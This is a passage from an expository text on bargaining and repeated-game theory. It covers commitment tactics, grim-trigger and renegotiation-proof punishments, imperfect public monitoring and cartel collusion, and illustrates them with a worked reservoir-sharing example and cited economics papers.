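An example shows why 50/50 can't last. Suppose each party has a 0.4 chance of facing a high cost of backing down, which leaves it stuck with its demand, and A raises its demand from 50 to 78 while B still asks for 50. If both can back down at no cost, they meet halfway, at 64 for A and 36 for B. B backs down whenever it can, because that brings it 30.4 units on average, compared with 30 for holding to its demand. A then gets 78 if only A is stuck, 64 if neither is, 50 if only B is, and nothing if both are. A's average is 53.8, so it gains from the raise, although 16% of bargains now fail. Once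 the chance of the high cost reaches one-half, neither party gains from such a raise and they can settle on 50 each, though equilibria with failed bargains also exist.

The danger shrinks if what each side would lose by retreating can take any value and both sides learn these losses before deciding whether to concede. Dutta thinks this fits many political disputes, and he cites the Indian campaigner Anna Hazare, who demanded an anti-corruption law that the government opposed. Neither side knew which way public opinion would swing when it took its position. Rallies and polls soon showed that the public backed Hazare and that he would lose more by retreating, and the government backed down.

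In this version, a greedy demand strengthens the opponent's commitment. If A demands 90 instead of 60, B gets only 10 instead of 40 by backing down, so even a small cost of backing down makes B stick to its own demand. Dutta shows that bargaining never fails in equilibrium if both sides face the same uncertain cost, or if their separate costs tend to be high enough. He assumes each side sees the costs with a tiny error, which rules out some equilibria possible under perfect information. In one of his examples, bargaining can fail if both sides see the costs exactly.

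Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, assumes that each party can back down from its demand at a cost that rises with the amount it gives up, and that both parties know these costs from the start. If their demands clash, they reach the compromise given by Nash's bargaining solution with these costs taken into account. In the game's only equilibrium, a party's share rises with its own marginal cost of backing down. Commitment in this model affects how much each party gets but doesn't prevent agreement.

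The same holds when parties whose demands clash can't negotiate a compromise and must either stick to their own demand or accept the other's. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, works out which splits survive. Suppose A loses 3 units for every unit it concedes, on top of the conceded unit itself, and B loses 2. An 80/20 split would not survive, because B could gain by raising its demand from 20 to 35. The demands would then exceed the pie by 15. If B backed down, it would end up with 20 − 30 = −10, which is worse than the 0 it would get from no deal. If A backed down, it would get 65 − 45 = 20, which is better than no deal. A would therefore give in, and B would get 35.

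In general, if A loses a units and B loses b units for each unit they concede, the ratio of B's share to A's must lie between b / (1 + a) and (1 + b) / a. When a = 3 and b = 2, A gets between 50 and 66.7 units. When a = 30 and b = 20, the range narrows to between 58.8 and 60.8. As a and b grow without limit in the ratio 3:2, the range shrinks to a 60/40 split.

This limit is Kalai's proportional solution, and the costs of backing down set the ratio of gains. Dutta's later model extends the result to parties who can make new demands after a failed round, in which case their discount factors also affect the ratio. Such parties may waste several rounds, starting with extreme demands and gradually softening them. Dutta gets a unique split by assuming that the parties know each other well enough to drop any plan they could both gain by renegotiating.

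Very weak commitments lead to Nash's solution instead. In Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, an attempt to commit rarely works, and the other side can't see whether it has. If neither party is bound, they can split the difference between their demands. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each party demands 50.5 of 100 units. By insisting on its demand, a party would gain half a unit 99% of the time and lose 49.5 units the other 1%, when the other side can't give way. On average the gain and loss cancel out, so neither party has a reason to insist. If the demands were further apart, a party would gain by insisting. As the chance of success shrinks, the demands converge on Nash's solution. If one party's attempts are more likely to work, it gets a larger share.

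Tatur's example is the Greek government, which announced "red lines" on pensions and labour law in its 2015 talks with creditors. Most observers doubted it would hold to them, and in July it accepted terms that crossed almost all of them. In a model like Tatur's, such announcements still make sense because they affect the terms of the compromise.

### Bargaining more than once

When bargaining continues over several rounds, committing to a demand in advance can delay agreement rather than prevent it. In Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014), *Tough negotiations*, commitments last from one round to the next but lapse at random, and a party whose commitment has lapsed can make a new one. The parties begin with incompatible demands and settle when one side's commitment lapses. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse faster, plausibly because an unbound party then loses less by waiting for the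 other side's commitment to end, so it won't accept a poor offer.

With three or more parties, whether commitment delays agreement also depends on the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models parties that each try to bind themselves to reject any offer below some threshold. If every party must consent, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay. If a deal can pass with one party left out, the delay disappears, because a party that asks for too much risks being excluded. This remedy isn't available to two parties, since neither can make a deal without the other.

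They may be able to use precedent, however. Pei models two parties who divide a new pie every period. Each can stay flexible or accept a small loss to bind itself to a share of at least half. If both stay flexible, they repeat the last division. If only one binds itself, it takes its share, the other gets the rest, and this division becomes the new precedent. If both bind themselves to shares that add up to more than the whole pie, they lose that period's pie and the precedent stays the same. Each extra unit is worth less to a party the more it already has, so an equal split creates the most total value.

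Pei constructs equilibria in which both parties commit to demanding half in almost every period. These equilibria require patient parties who lose little by committing, and they are possible because the parties' own divisions set the precedent. If the precedent changed for reasons outside the parties' control, the model would reduce to Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, and the parties would never commit to demanding less than the whole pie.

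If B stays flexible to save the small cost of committing, A is tempted to demand everything, which would win A this period's pie and a favourable precedent for later ones. If B commits to demanding half and A still demands everything, neither party gets any of the pie and the precedent doesn't change, so committing protects B from A's demand. To keep these incentives in balance, each party must occasionally demand everything or stay flexible, but the probability of doing so approaches zero as patience grows and the cost falls. Pei proves that these equilibria exist, but real parties might not play them. In his model, the parties can also get stuck demanding everything from each other once the precedent is badly lopsided.

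People in a laboratory did commit to about half, even in a game with no precedents. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of players divide 12 euros. One player proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. Without a deal, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. When only the responder could set a binding minimum in advance, most responders asked for around half, although a self-interested responder should have demanded 10 euros, since the proposer would settle for 2 or more.

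When both could commit, the responders' demands were even closer to half, and proposers committed to half as well, though they had nothing to gain by it. In the later rounds of both versions with commitments, players lost almost no value, whereas many offers still failed in the version without them. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity explain the pattern best. But commitments in their experiment never failed, so the players didn't face the gamble that causes the clashes in the 2008 model.

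### When the other side sees a commitment through noise

Schelling thought a commitment was useless unless the other side could see it. Kyle Bagwell argued in *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) that a commitment may be useless even when the other side sees it almost perfectly.

His argument carries over to the pie of 100. Suppose only A can bind itself to demanding 80, and it always succeeds by giving up 2 units. B then decides whether to settle for 20 or hold out for 50. If B holds out after A has bound itself, both get nothing from the pie, but if A is unbound, they split it 50/50. When B can see exactly what A did, A binds itself, B settles, and A ends up with 78.

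Now suppose B's observation is wrong 1% of the time. If B were certain that A always binds itself, it would treat any sign to the contrary as an error and settle for 20 regardless. But then A could save the 2 units by staying unbound and still get 80, so there is no equilibrium in which A always binds itself. If neither party randomises, the only equilibrium is for A to stay unbound and B to hold out, treating any sign of a commitment as an error. A then gets 50, and lowering the error rate doesn't help unless it falls to zero.

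The argument works because A would rather be unbound once B's response is fixed. If binding had no drawback for A, A would have no reason to skip it, and the 80/20 split could persist despite the noise. Bagwell's problem therefore affects burdensome commitments and commitments to restraint more than greedy demands that are easy to make binding. For example, if A fits a narrow outlet pipe to reassure B, A would prefer a wide one whenever B's behaviour didn't depend on the pipe.

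Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomised choices. The example also has an equilibrium in which A binds itself about 99.3% of the time. B always settles when it sees a commitment. When it sees none, it still settles about 93% of the time, because there is a 60% chance that its observation is wrong. B's occasional refusals make binding worth the 2 units. A expects about 77.9 units, nearly as much as with perfect observation, and the gap closes as errors become rarer.

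Van Damme and Hurkens also argued, from a theory of how players choose among equilibria, that rational players would select this one. Without that theory, the same small error still allows two very different predictions. The ability to commit is worth almost 28 units to A if B expects A to bind itself, and nothing if B expects A to stay unbound.

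## Which divisions will both sides keep if every action is visible?

Suppose A and B can both see every withdrawal from the reservoir, and neither has made a binding commitment. If A overdraws, B will know, and only B's response keeps A to its share.

The simplest plan is to keep the agreed shares until somebody grabs, and then for both to grab in every later season. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. To find out how patient a user must be for the plan to work, let s be its agreed share, m its grab payoff and d its conflict payoff. Keeping the agreement brings s every season. Grabbing brings m once and d ever after, which is worth (1 − δ)m + δd a season in normalised terms, where δ is the discount factor. The user therefore keeps to its share if

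δ ≥ (m − s) / (m − d).

Each side's threshold is the one-time gain from a grab divided by the sum of that gain and the loss in each later season. Under the 60/40 split, the threshold is 30/65, or 0.46, for A and 20/35, or 0.57, for B. If both have the same discount factor, it must be at least 0.57 for both to keep the split.

| Split (A/B) | Where it comes from | A's threshold | B's threshold | Both keep it from |
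|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | Nash's solution, equal awards | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| 54.4/45.6 | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 57.5/42.5 | Equal thresholds | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60/40 | Proportional to claims | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 65/35 | Equal losses, contested garment | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A harsher punishment would lower these thresholds, but neither user can hold the other below 25 units.

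The formula also gives the smallest share that will keep a user in the agreement, m − δ(m − d). With a discount factor of 0.9, A needs at least 31.5 units and B at least 28.5. Since B wants no more than 60, any split that gives A between 40 and 71.5 will last. At 0.6, A's share has to be between 51 and 61. At 0.5, A's share has to be exactly 57.5, and with a discount factor below 0.5 no fixed split will last.

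### The split that is easiest to keep

The threshold can also be written as 1 − (s − d)/(m − d). The fraction compares what a user gains from the agreement with what it would gain from a successful grab, both measured from conflict. Moving a unit of water from B to A lowers A's threshold and raises B's. The larger of the two is therefore as small as possible when they are equal, which happens when

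(s − d)/(m − d) is the same for A and B.

So the easiest split to keep gives each party a gain over conflict proportional to its m − d. In the reservoir example, m − d is 65 for A and 35 for B, so A gets 32.5 of the 50 units of joint gain and B gets 17.5. The resulting split is 57.5/42.5.

This has the same form as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which makes gains proportional to each party's best possible gain, but it uses the grab payoff in place of the best possible payoff. In the reservoir, the two payoffs are equal if agreements that leave one user worse off than conflict are also counted, so the version of the solution that counts them gives 57.5/42.5 too. The payoffs would differ if A spilled 10 units whenever it forced the sluice, because its grab payoff would be 80 but its best possible agreement would still give it 90.

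Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, proposed that firms in a cartel would settle on the agreement that tempts them all equally to cheat, an idea now known as balanced temptation. Guigou and de Lamirande (2015), in *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes*, use it to find the lowest discount factor at which two managers can keep a cartel going. Each manager's pay rises with their own firm's profit and falls with some fraction of the rival's. The payoff from cheating depends on how the quotas are split, because a firm with a small quota leaves its rival more of the market to exploit.

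Suppose the first manager's pay falls by half of the rival's profit and the second manager's doesn't depend on the rival at all. Under Guigou and de Lamirande's formulas, the first firm then produces 60% of the cartel's output, and both managers need a discount factor of about 0.551. If each manager's pay instead fell by a quarter of the rival's profit, the firms would split the output equally and the managers would need about 0.558. With the average fraction held constant, differences between firms therefore make collusion slightly easier in this model, although economists generally expect them to make it harder.

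In the reservoir, such differences don't change the lowest workable discount factor, which is one minus the ratio of the joint gain from agreement to the sum of the two values of m − d, here 1 − 50/100 = 0.5. Two users who claimed 75 units each would also need 0.5.

### Must a fair split also be a stable one?

At a discount factor of 0.9, the users are patient enough that every split in the table lasts, so they can choose one on any grounds, including fairness. Less patient users may have to give up the split they consider fair. At 0.55, they could keep 57.5/42.5 but not 60/40, even if both thought the split should be based on their claims.

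Balanced temptation is hard to defend as a standard of fairness, since it gives more to whoever could gain more by cheating. Suppose A buys a bigger pump that raises its grab payoff from 90 to 100, while its conflict payoff stays at 25. The balanced split moves to 59.1/40.9, although A needs no more water than before. B could reasonably call the extra water a bribe. At a discount factor of 0.55, B would still have good reason to accept the new split, because the old one would no longer keep A from grabbing and B would rather have 40.9 units than 25.

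Equal thresholds are also no longer the right target when the users differ in patience. If A's discount factor is 0.8 and B's is 0.4, A needs at least 38 units and B at least 46, so the 57.5/42.5 split fails because B gets only 42.5, while a 50/50 split holds.

Andersson (2006), in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, calls Friedman's choice of the equally tempting agreement ad hoc and doubts that it describes what firms do. In his model, two firms take turns proposing how to share a market. A firm that undercuts the agreed price takes the whole market once, after which both earn nothing, so each firm needs a share of at least one minus its discount factor to keep to the agreement. An impatient firm is in a weaker bargaining position because it is eager to settle, but it also needs a larger share to keep it from undercutting.

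The second effect can be much stronger. Suppose a patient firm with a discount factor of 0.8 makes the first offer to an impatient firm with a discount factor of 0.4. If neither could cheat, the impatient firm would accept about 12% of the market. Because the impatient firm can cheat, the patient firm has to offer it 60%. The firms in this model consider only agreements that both would keep, and within that limit they bargain for as much as they can get.

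Disputes over shares seem to be a serious problem for real cartels. Andersson quotes a survey by Levenstein and Suslow, which found that bargaining problems ended about a quarter of cartel episodes and were much more likely than secret cheating to undermine a cartel. A split chosen only because it minimises temptation could fail in the same way if one side keeps disputing the other's larger share.

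### When power shifts

The grim trigger deters a grab only if the victim can still retaliate next season. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a fight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Patience can't help them, because whoever is shot can't retaliate. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages between states are rarely this extreme and mostly narrow the range of peaceful bargains.

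The thresholds also assume that payoffs stay the same from season to season. Fearon shows how an agreement can fail when payoffs change, even if both sides see everything and agree about the odds. In his model, a rising state A makes a demand in each period, and a declining state B either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war controls the prize from then on. Fearon gives each side a fixed cost of fighting, whereas Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, assumes that war destroys a fraction of the prize in every period.

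Suppose the prize is worth 1 per period, the discount factor is 0.9 and war destroys a tenth of the prize. The prize is then worth 10 in total under peace and 9 after a war. Suppose also that B would win a war with probability 0.6 now but only 0.2 from the next period on.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. If it waits, a war next period would be worth only 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 to it, so A will then leave it just that much. A can offer B at most this period's whole prize, worth 1, to keep the peace now. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 2.62 to B, which is less than the 5.4 it expects from fighting, so B fights.

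War leaves both sides worse off than a lasting split would. If B got 60% of the prize in every period, it would have 6 in total and A would have 4, compared with 5.4 and 3.6 from war. But once A is strong, it can expect 0.72 a period from fighting, so it will no longer accept 0.4. B knows this, and A can't credibly promise to keep to the split.

The 2.62 figure depends on A making the demands. In Powell's version, B, the declining side, makes the offers, which improves its position. A can still secure 7.2 by force from the next period on, so at most 2.8 is left for B. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52 to B, still well short of 5.4.

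Powell gives a general condition under which the parties can't avoid a fight, which is that the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than both sides would save by keeping the peace. In the example, A can secure 3.6 today and 7.2 tomorrow. The 7.2 is worth 6.48 today, so the growth is 2.88, which is more than the 1 that peace saves.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If B's chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.2 in eight equal steps, one per period, A could always offer B enough to keep it from fighting. B would get about 95% of the prize in the first period, 63% in the eighth and 18% after that. Patience sustains the reservoir agreement, but it makes a sudden shift more dangerous. When A makes the demands, B would accept all of today's prize and a poor share later if it were impatient enough, with a discount factor below about 0.56.

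An agreement can itself shift power, for instance when one state cedes a mountain pass to another. In Powell's version of this problem, small changes in strength need not lead to war. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a fight between very patient states is certain only if ceding the pass raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 11 percentage points.

Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. He finds some of this reasoning among German leaders in 1914, who worried about Russia's growing power, though he doubts that it caused the war by itself. A rising state can sometimes remove the danger by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which states that gained territory were expected to let others make gains too, as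 an example of this.

### Would they carry out the punishment?

The grim trigger still has a problem in the reservoir, where there is no such shift in power. Once A has grabbed, the plan leaves both users with 25 units in every later season. A could propose going back to the 57.5/42.5 split, and B would gain 17.5 units a season by agreeing. But if A expects B to agree, the threat of punishment does not deter A from grabbing, and A can grab again each time they return to the split.

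Joseph Farrell proposed in 1983 that theorists should count only "renegotiation-proof" equilibria, those the players would not jointly abandon after one of them cheats. *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (van Damme, 1989) examined how much cooperation is still possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma under this restriction. *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) then generalised van Damme's observations into a theorem on how players can sustain cooperation when no punishment is allowed to harm both of them.

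The punishments work because the punisher gains from carrying them out. If A grabs, B takes its full 60 units for the next three seasons while A keeps to its share and gets 20. Then they return to 57.5/42.5. If A grabs again during the punishment, the three seasons start again. If B grabs, A takes 90 units for one season while B keeps to its share and gets 10. B has no reason to let A off early, because it gets 60 units a season during the punishment and 42.5 afterwards. Likewise, A gets 90 units while punishing B and 57.5 afterwards.

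This plan works if the discount factor is at least about 0.54, compared with 0.50 for the grim trigger. The threshold is higher because the cheater has to cooperate in its own punishment, which it will do only if the return to normal shares is worth waiting for.

Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that if the players are patient enough, almost every two-player game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium of this kind that wastes nothing as long as nobody cheats. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found a mistake in another of Farrell and Maskin's 1989 proofs and corrected it under slightly stricter conditions.

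These results use a weak test, which covers only whether both players would prefer another stage of the same plan, when they might prefer something outside it. While B is punishing A, 20 units of water go to waste each season. At a discount factor of 0.9, the three-season punishment and the return to normal are worth about 47 units a season to each user, so both would rather switch to 50/50 for good. The prospect of that switch would still deter A from cheating, because a grab followed by 50/50 forever is worth 54 units a season to A, less than the 57.5 it gets by staying honest. Renegotiation undermines the agreement if the cheater gets its old terms back, but not necessarily if the victim can insist on better ones.

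Miller and Watson's *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation* adds this bargaining to the model. The players negotiate at the start of every period and can pay each other money. If they fail to agree, they may act in ways that hurt them both until they next negotiate, as when workers strike or a firm locks them out. Miller and Watson object that the earlier theory in effect has players behave equally well whether or not they have reached an agreement.

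A past grab can then count against the cheater by changing what happens if talks fail. Suppose that after A's grab, failure means a season in which B takes 60 units and A gets 20. Resuming the old shares would save 20 units. If the users have equal bargaining power, they split that saving, so A should end up with the equivalent of 30 units and B with 70. A draws its usual 57.5 and pays B compensation worth 27.5. At a discount factor of 0.9, two seasons of these payments are worth more than the 32.5 units A gained by grabbing, and no water is wasted.

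## What does it cost when both sides see the same noisy signal?

When A and B can see every withdrawal, neither loses anything to punishments as long as both comply, because the punishments are never carried out. But if they can see only the shared gauge of the water level, a low reading can mean either a dry spell or that someone took too much. If they punish low readings by opening both sluices, they will sometimes do so after a season in which nobody took too much.

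Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel whose firms see the market price but not each other's output, while demand fluctuates. The firms hold back output until the price falls below a trigger level, and then they fight a price war. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm can work this out, so they all know weak demand caused the low price. They fight anyway, because if they let low prices pass, no firm would have a reason to hold back.

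Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986) showed in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* that some of the best symmetric plans in this model use only two output levels, one for cooperation and one for price wars. During a price war, the firms produce far more than they do when cooperating, and very low prices make an early return to cooperation more likely.

### The price of deterrence

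To calculate how much these false alarms lower a user's average payoff, let p be the probability of a low reading if both users comply and q the probability if one of them grabs. After a low reading, the users draw lots in public and end the agreement for good with probability θ. As before, s is a user's agreed share, m its grab payoff, d its conflict payoff and δ its discount factor. V is its average payoff from the whole plan.

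A grab gains the user m − s once and raises the chance of a low reading by q − p. Grabbing doesn't pay if

(1 − δ)(m − s) ≤ δ(q − p)θ(V − d).

A user who complies still risks a low reading, so

V = (1 − δ)s + δV − δpθ(V − d).

If θ is just large enough to deter a grab, the two sides of the first line are equal. Substituting into the second line gives

V = s − (m − s) / (q/p − 1).

With the 57.5/42.5 split, p = 0.1 and q = 0.5, A's average payoff falls by 32.5/4 to about 49.4 units, and B's falls by 17.5/4 to about 38.1. Together they lose 12.5 of the 100 units, a quarter of what they gain by agreeing.

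The formula no longer contains the discount factor, so patience doesn't reduce this loss. At a discount factor of 0.9, θ has to be about 0.37, and the agreement lasts 27 seasons on average. At 0.99, θ can be about 0.03 and the agreement lasts roughly 300 seasons, but the users also care more about the seasons after it ends.

Even the harshest plan, which ends the agreement after every low reading, deters a grab only if the parties are patient enough. Their discount factor must be at least 0.77, compared with 0.50 when everything is visible. If q is 0.2 or less, no plan of this form works at any discount factor. At q = 0.2, the formula gives a loss of 32.5 units for A and 17.5 for B, which is all that they gain from agreeing.

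The loss also depends on the split, because ending the agreement hurts both users and the threat of ending it has to be strong enough to deter the one who is more tempted.

| Split (A/B) | Average payoffs with the gauge | Units lost | Both keep it from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 40 / 40 | 20 | 0.87 |
| 57.5/42.5 | 49.4 / 38.1 | 12.5 | 0.77 |
| 60/40 | 48.3 / 35 | 16.7 | 0.83 |
| 65/35 | 40 / 28.8 | 31.3 | 0.94 |

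A would do worse with 60 or 65 units than with 57.5. A's larger share makes B more tempted to grab, so the agreement has to end more often, and A loses more from this than it gains from the extra water.

### Which readings should count as low

The formula depends on the ratio of q to p, so the users should react to readings that are much more likely after a grab than without one. If the gauge's noise is normally distributed, very low readings are the strongest evidence of a grab. The table shows three alarm levels for the 57.5/42.5 split, assuming a grab lowers the average reading by two standard deviations of the noise.

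| Chance of an alarm if both comply | Chance if one grabs | Units lost | Both comply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 7.5 | 0.64 |
| 1% | 37% | 1.4 | 0.74 |
| 0.1% | 14% | 0.4 | 0.88 |

An alarm level that is harder to trigger wastes less water but misses more grabs, so users must care more about the future for the threat to deter them. Very patient users can make the loss as small as they like.

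This remedy works only if the signal can take extreme values. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, contrast this case with a partnership that Radner, Myerson and Maskin studied in 1986, in which the partners see only whether a project succeeded or failed. A single failure is never strong enough evidence of shirking, and even the best equilibria waste a share of the value that doesn't shrink as the partners become more patient.

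### Signals that show who grabbed

Water goes to waste because the users punish both sides. If they tried to avoid this by having A pay B after a low reading, they would reward B for grabbing, since B's grab also makes a low reading more likely.

If each outlet has its own noisy gauge and both users can read both gauges, each user can pay the other when its own gauge gives a bad reading. Suppose each gauge gives a bad reading with probability 0.1 if its user complies and 0.5 if that user grabs, so grabbing raises the probability by 0.4. A pays B 81.25 units after a bad reading at A's outlet, and B pays A 43.75 after a bad reading at B's. Grabbing gains A 32.5 units but raises A's expected payment by 0.4 × 81.25 = 32.5. It gains B 17.5 but raises B's expected payment by 0.4 × 43.75 = 17.5. Neither user is better off grabbing, and no water is wasted because every payment goes to the other user.

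Because the signal is noisy, users who keep to the agreement still pay penalties. A pays about 8.1 units a season on average and receives about 4.4, so B can pay A a fixed 3.75 at the start of each season to bring the average split back to 57.5/42.5. The penalty for a bad reading is more than A's water for a season, so A would have to pay it in money or over several seasons.

No court needs to enforce the payments, because both users can see whether a payment arrives. If A refuses to pay, B can end the agreement, as it would after a grab under full visibility. Refusing saves A 81.25 units but loses it 32.5 in every later season, so A will pay if its discount factor is at least 0.71. B's threshold is the same. Sannikov and Skrzypacz use this threat to enforce payments in one of their examples.

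*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) proves a general version of this result that doesn't require money. If the public signals meet certain conditions, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Instead of paying money, a user can accept a smaller share later. At a discount factor of 0.99, giving up about 0.8 units in every later season is as large a loss to A as paying 81.25 now.

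One condition, individual full rank, requires each of a player's actions to produce a pattern of signals that no mixture of that player's other actions can reproduce. If A's grab left the odds of every reading unchanged, no reward or penalty could deter it. Another condition is that the players can tell A's deviations from B's, so that they know whom to penalize.

With only the shared gauge, a grab by either user makes a low reading 50% likely, so the users can't tell A's grab from B's. Different probabilities wouldn't be enough to fix this, because if B's grab made a low reading only 30% likely, A could produce the same 30% by grabbing half the time. The gauge therefore needs at least three readings, for example "normal", "low" and "low and muddy", with mud more likely when A's sluice is open.

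*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) states this requirement formally as pairwise full rank. Each player has a list with one row per action, which gives the probability of each signal if that player takes the action while the other sticks to the plan. With the compliance row, which appears in both lists, counted only once, no row may be a weighted combination of the others.

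The blog post *Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin* (2010) distinguishes two versions of the theorem. If players punish by returning to a one-period equilibrium, the conditions need to hold for only one way of playing. Harsher punishments require individual full rank for every combination of non-random actions. This makes no difference in the reservoir, because one-season equilibrium play already holds both users to 25 units.

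Songzi Du later found a mistake in the proof of a lemma about rewarding and punishing players without lowering a weighted total of their payoffs. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin supplied a correct proof in an *Erratum*.

### When quick reactions make things worse

Users who see everything need less patience if they can respond sooner, but when they rely on a shared gauge, quick responses can make an agreement impossible. This happens at the reservoir when users can read the gauge and change their withdrawals several times a season. Suppose, as before, that a grab lasting the whole season lowers the average reading by two standard deviations, and that the discount factor is 0.9 per season. In each interval, the users pick the best alarm level for an agreement that ends after an alarm.

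If the users read and react once a season, together they lose about 0.3 units a season. At four times a season they lose about 3.6, and at 25 times about 25, which is half the gain from agreeing. At 50 times a season, no alarm level deters a grab. A grab in a fiftieth of a season brings only a fiftieth of the gain, but it moves the average reading for that interval by just 0.28 standard deviations. To catch such grabs often enough, the users would have to accept so many false alarms that little of the agreement would remain.

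They might instead ignore the gauge until the end of the season and then judge all the readings together. This doesn't work if they can see readings as they arrive. After a wet first half, A can take too much with little risk of setting off the alarm. If the first half is dry, each user would like the other to hold back and raise the final average. Because each expects the other to do part of the holding back, both have more reason to take too much from the start.

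Sannikov and Skrzypacz proved that when two firms sell the same product and see only a noisy market price, the highest profits they can sustain fall to the level of ordinary competition as the time between output decisions shrinks to zero. In their numerical example, perfect collusion would raise profits by 12.5%, but firms that adjust output 100 times a year gain at most about 1.5%.

Payments between the firms don't help, because the price depends only on total output. Any payment that discourages one firm from overproducing encourages the other. When Sannikov and Skrzypacz add the two firms' conditions for compliance, the payments cancel, leaving the condition for a punishment that both firms suffer.

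The proof also requires information to arrive gradually. Sannikov and Skrzypacz compare their model with one by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991), in which evidence arrives in sudden events. In that model, some cooperation can survive frequent decisions if the events are signs of cheating, but not if they are signs of good behaviour. In the second case the players have to punish whenever no event occurs, and most short intervals pass without one.

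A limit on what one party can take may also restore cooperation. Sannikov and Skrzypacz give an example in which firms take turns as the sole producer and each has just enough capacity to produce the monopoly output. The producing firm can't overproduce, so a low price suggests that the idle firm produced too, and payments can deter this without wasting profit. In the reservoir, a pipe that stops A from drawing more than 57.5 units would have the same effect. B would then pay A 43.75 units after a low reading on the shared gauge.

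The makers of lysine, an amino acid, ran into this problem when they formed a cartel. They first tried to maintain a target price, and when the price fell, European executives blamed the American company ADM. ADM was overproducing, but they couldn't prove it from the price alone. The members then agreed to have a trade association collect each company's output figures every month. A company that had sold more than its allotment would have to buy lysine from those that had sold less. If the companies reported honestly, the figures showed who had overproduced, and monthly totals were less noisy than day-to-day prices.

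### Bargaining power and weak evidence

If a party refuses to pay, the parties may renegotiate instead of ending the agreement. In Miller and Watson's model, the players' bargaining power determines how much a bad signal worsens a player's position in the next negotiation.

In one of their examples, an employer sees a worker's output but not the worker's effort. Suppose effort costs the worker 4 and yields output worth 20 half the time and nothing otherwise. Effort then creates an average joint gain of 6 per period. The worker gains nothing under the worst possible terms and gets a share of the 6 equal to their bargaining power under the best. If the two sides have equal power, the best terms are worth 3 more per period to the worker than the worst. If the worker has only a tenth of the power, the difference is 0.6.

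The worker has a reason to make an effort only if high output brings a larger reward than low output. With equal bargaining power, the parties need a discount factor of about 0.73 to sustain effort, but if the worker has only a tenth of the power, they need about 0.93. A worker with no power would get the same reward after high or low output, and so would make no effort, however patient. Too much bargaining power can therefore leave an employer worse off.

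Unequal bargaining power helps in other games, such as Miller and Watson's Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action that adds another equilibrium. Patient players in that game can reach the efficient outcome only if their bargaining power is unequal. They also conjecture that in symmetric games the players can achieve the highest total payoff when one side has all the power, but their 2009 draft only outlines a proof.

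### Plans that don't depend on exact patience

The 0.37 chance of ending the reservoir agreement was right for a discount factor of 0.9. If the users' discount factor is instead 0.99, they will still comply, but A's average payoff drops to about 32 units because the agreement ends much sooner than it needs to. They would do better to suspend the agreement for five seasons after a low reading and then resume it. With this plan, A gets about 48.7 units at a discount factor of 0.9 and 46.9 at 0.99. Both users comply at any discount factor above about 0.87.

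Cavounidis and colleagues call a plan a Blackwell equilibrium if it remains optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. The five-season suspension passes this test, but some more efficient plans fail it because they require players to randomise.

In one example, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a bad public signal appears 10% of the time if both players cooperate, 20% if one defects and 90% if both do. If the players don't randomise, the best average payoff they can get in a symmetric equilibrium is 1 each, even if they are very patient. They can raise this to about 1.04 by each secretly defecting about 5% of the time. These defections waste some value, but they make extra defections easier to detect, because a player who defects more often than planned risks doing so at the same time as the other, when the chance of a bad signal is 90%.

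For this to work, each player must be exactly indifferent between cooperating and defecting, which requires punishments tuned to the exact discount factor. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that under noisy public monitoring, and without a public lottery, Blackwell equilibria almost never allow such randomising unless the actions already form a one-period equilibrium. They still prove a version of the folk theorem if the signals satisfy pairwise full rank for every combination of non-random actions and meet a milder technical condition. They also show that, for one class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent defection is the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome when each player gets only an independent private signal.

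### Statistical tests as triggers

The triggers so far respond to one reading at a time. In *Test-then-Punish*, Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) let evidence accumulate instead. The players have agreed to randomise, and they can see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them. If A may draw extra water in a random 10% of seasons, for example, two such draws in a row don't prove a violation, but extra draws in half of the last 40 seasons are strong evidence that A is exceeding its allowance. The players keep testing each other's records and switch permanently to punishment when a test rejects the claim that someone is following the plan.

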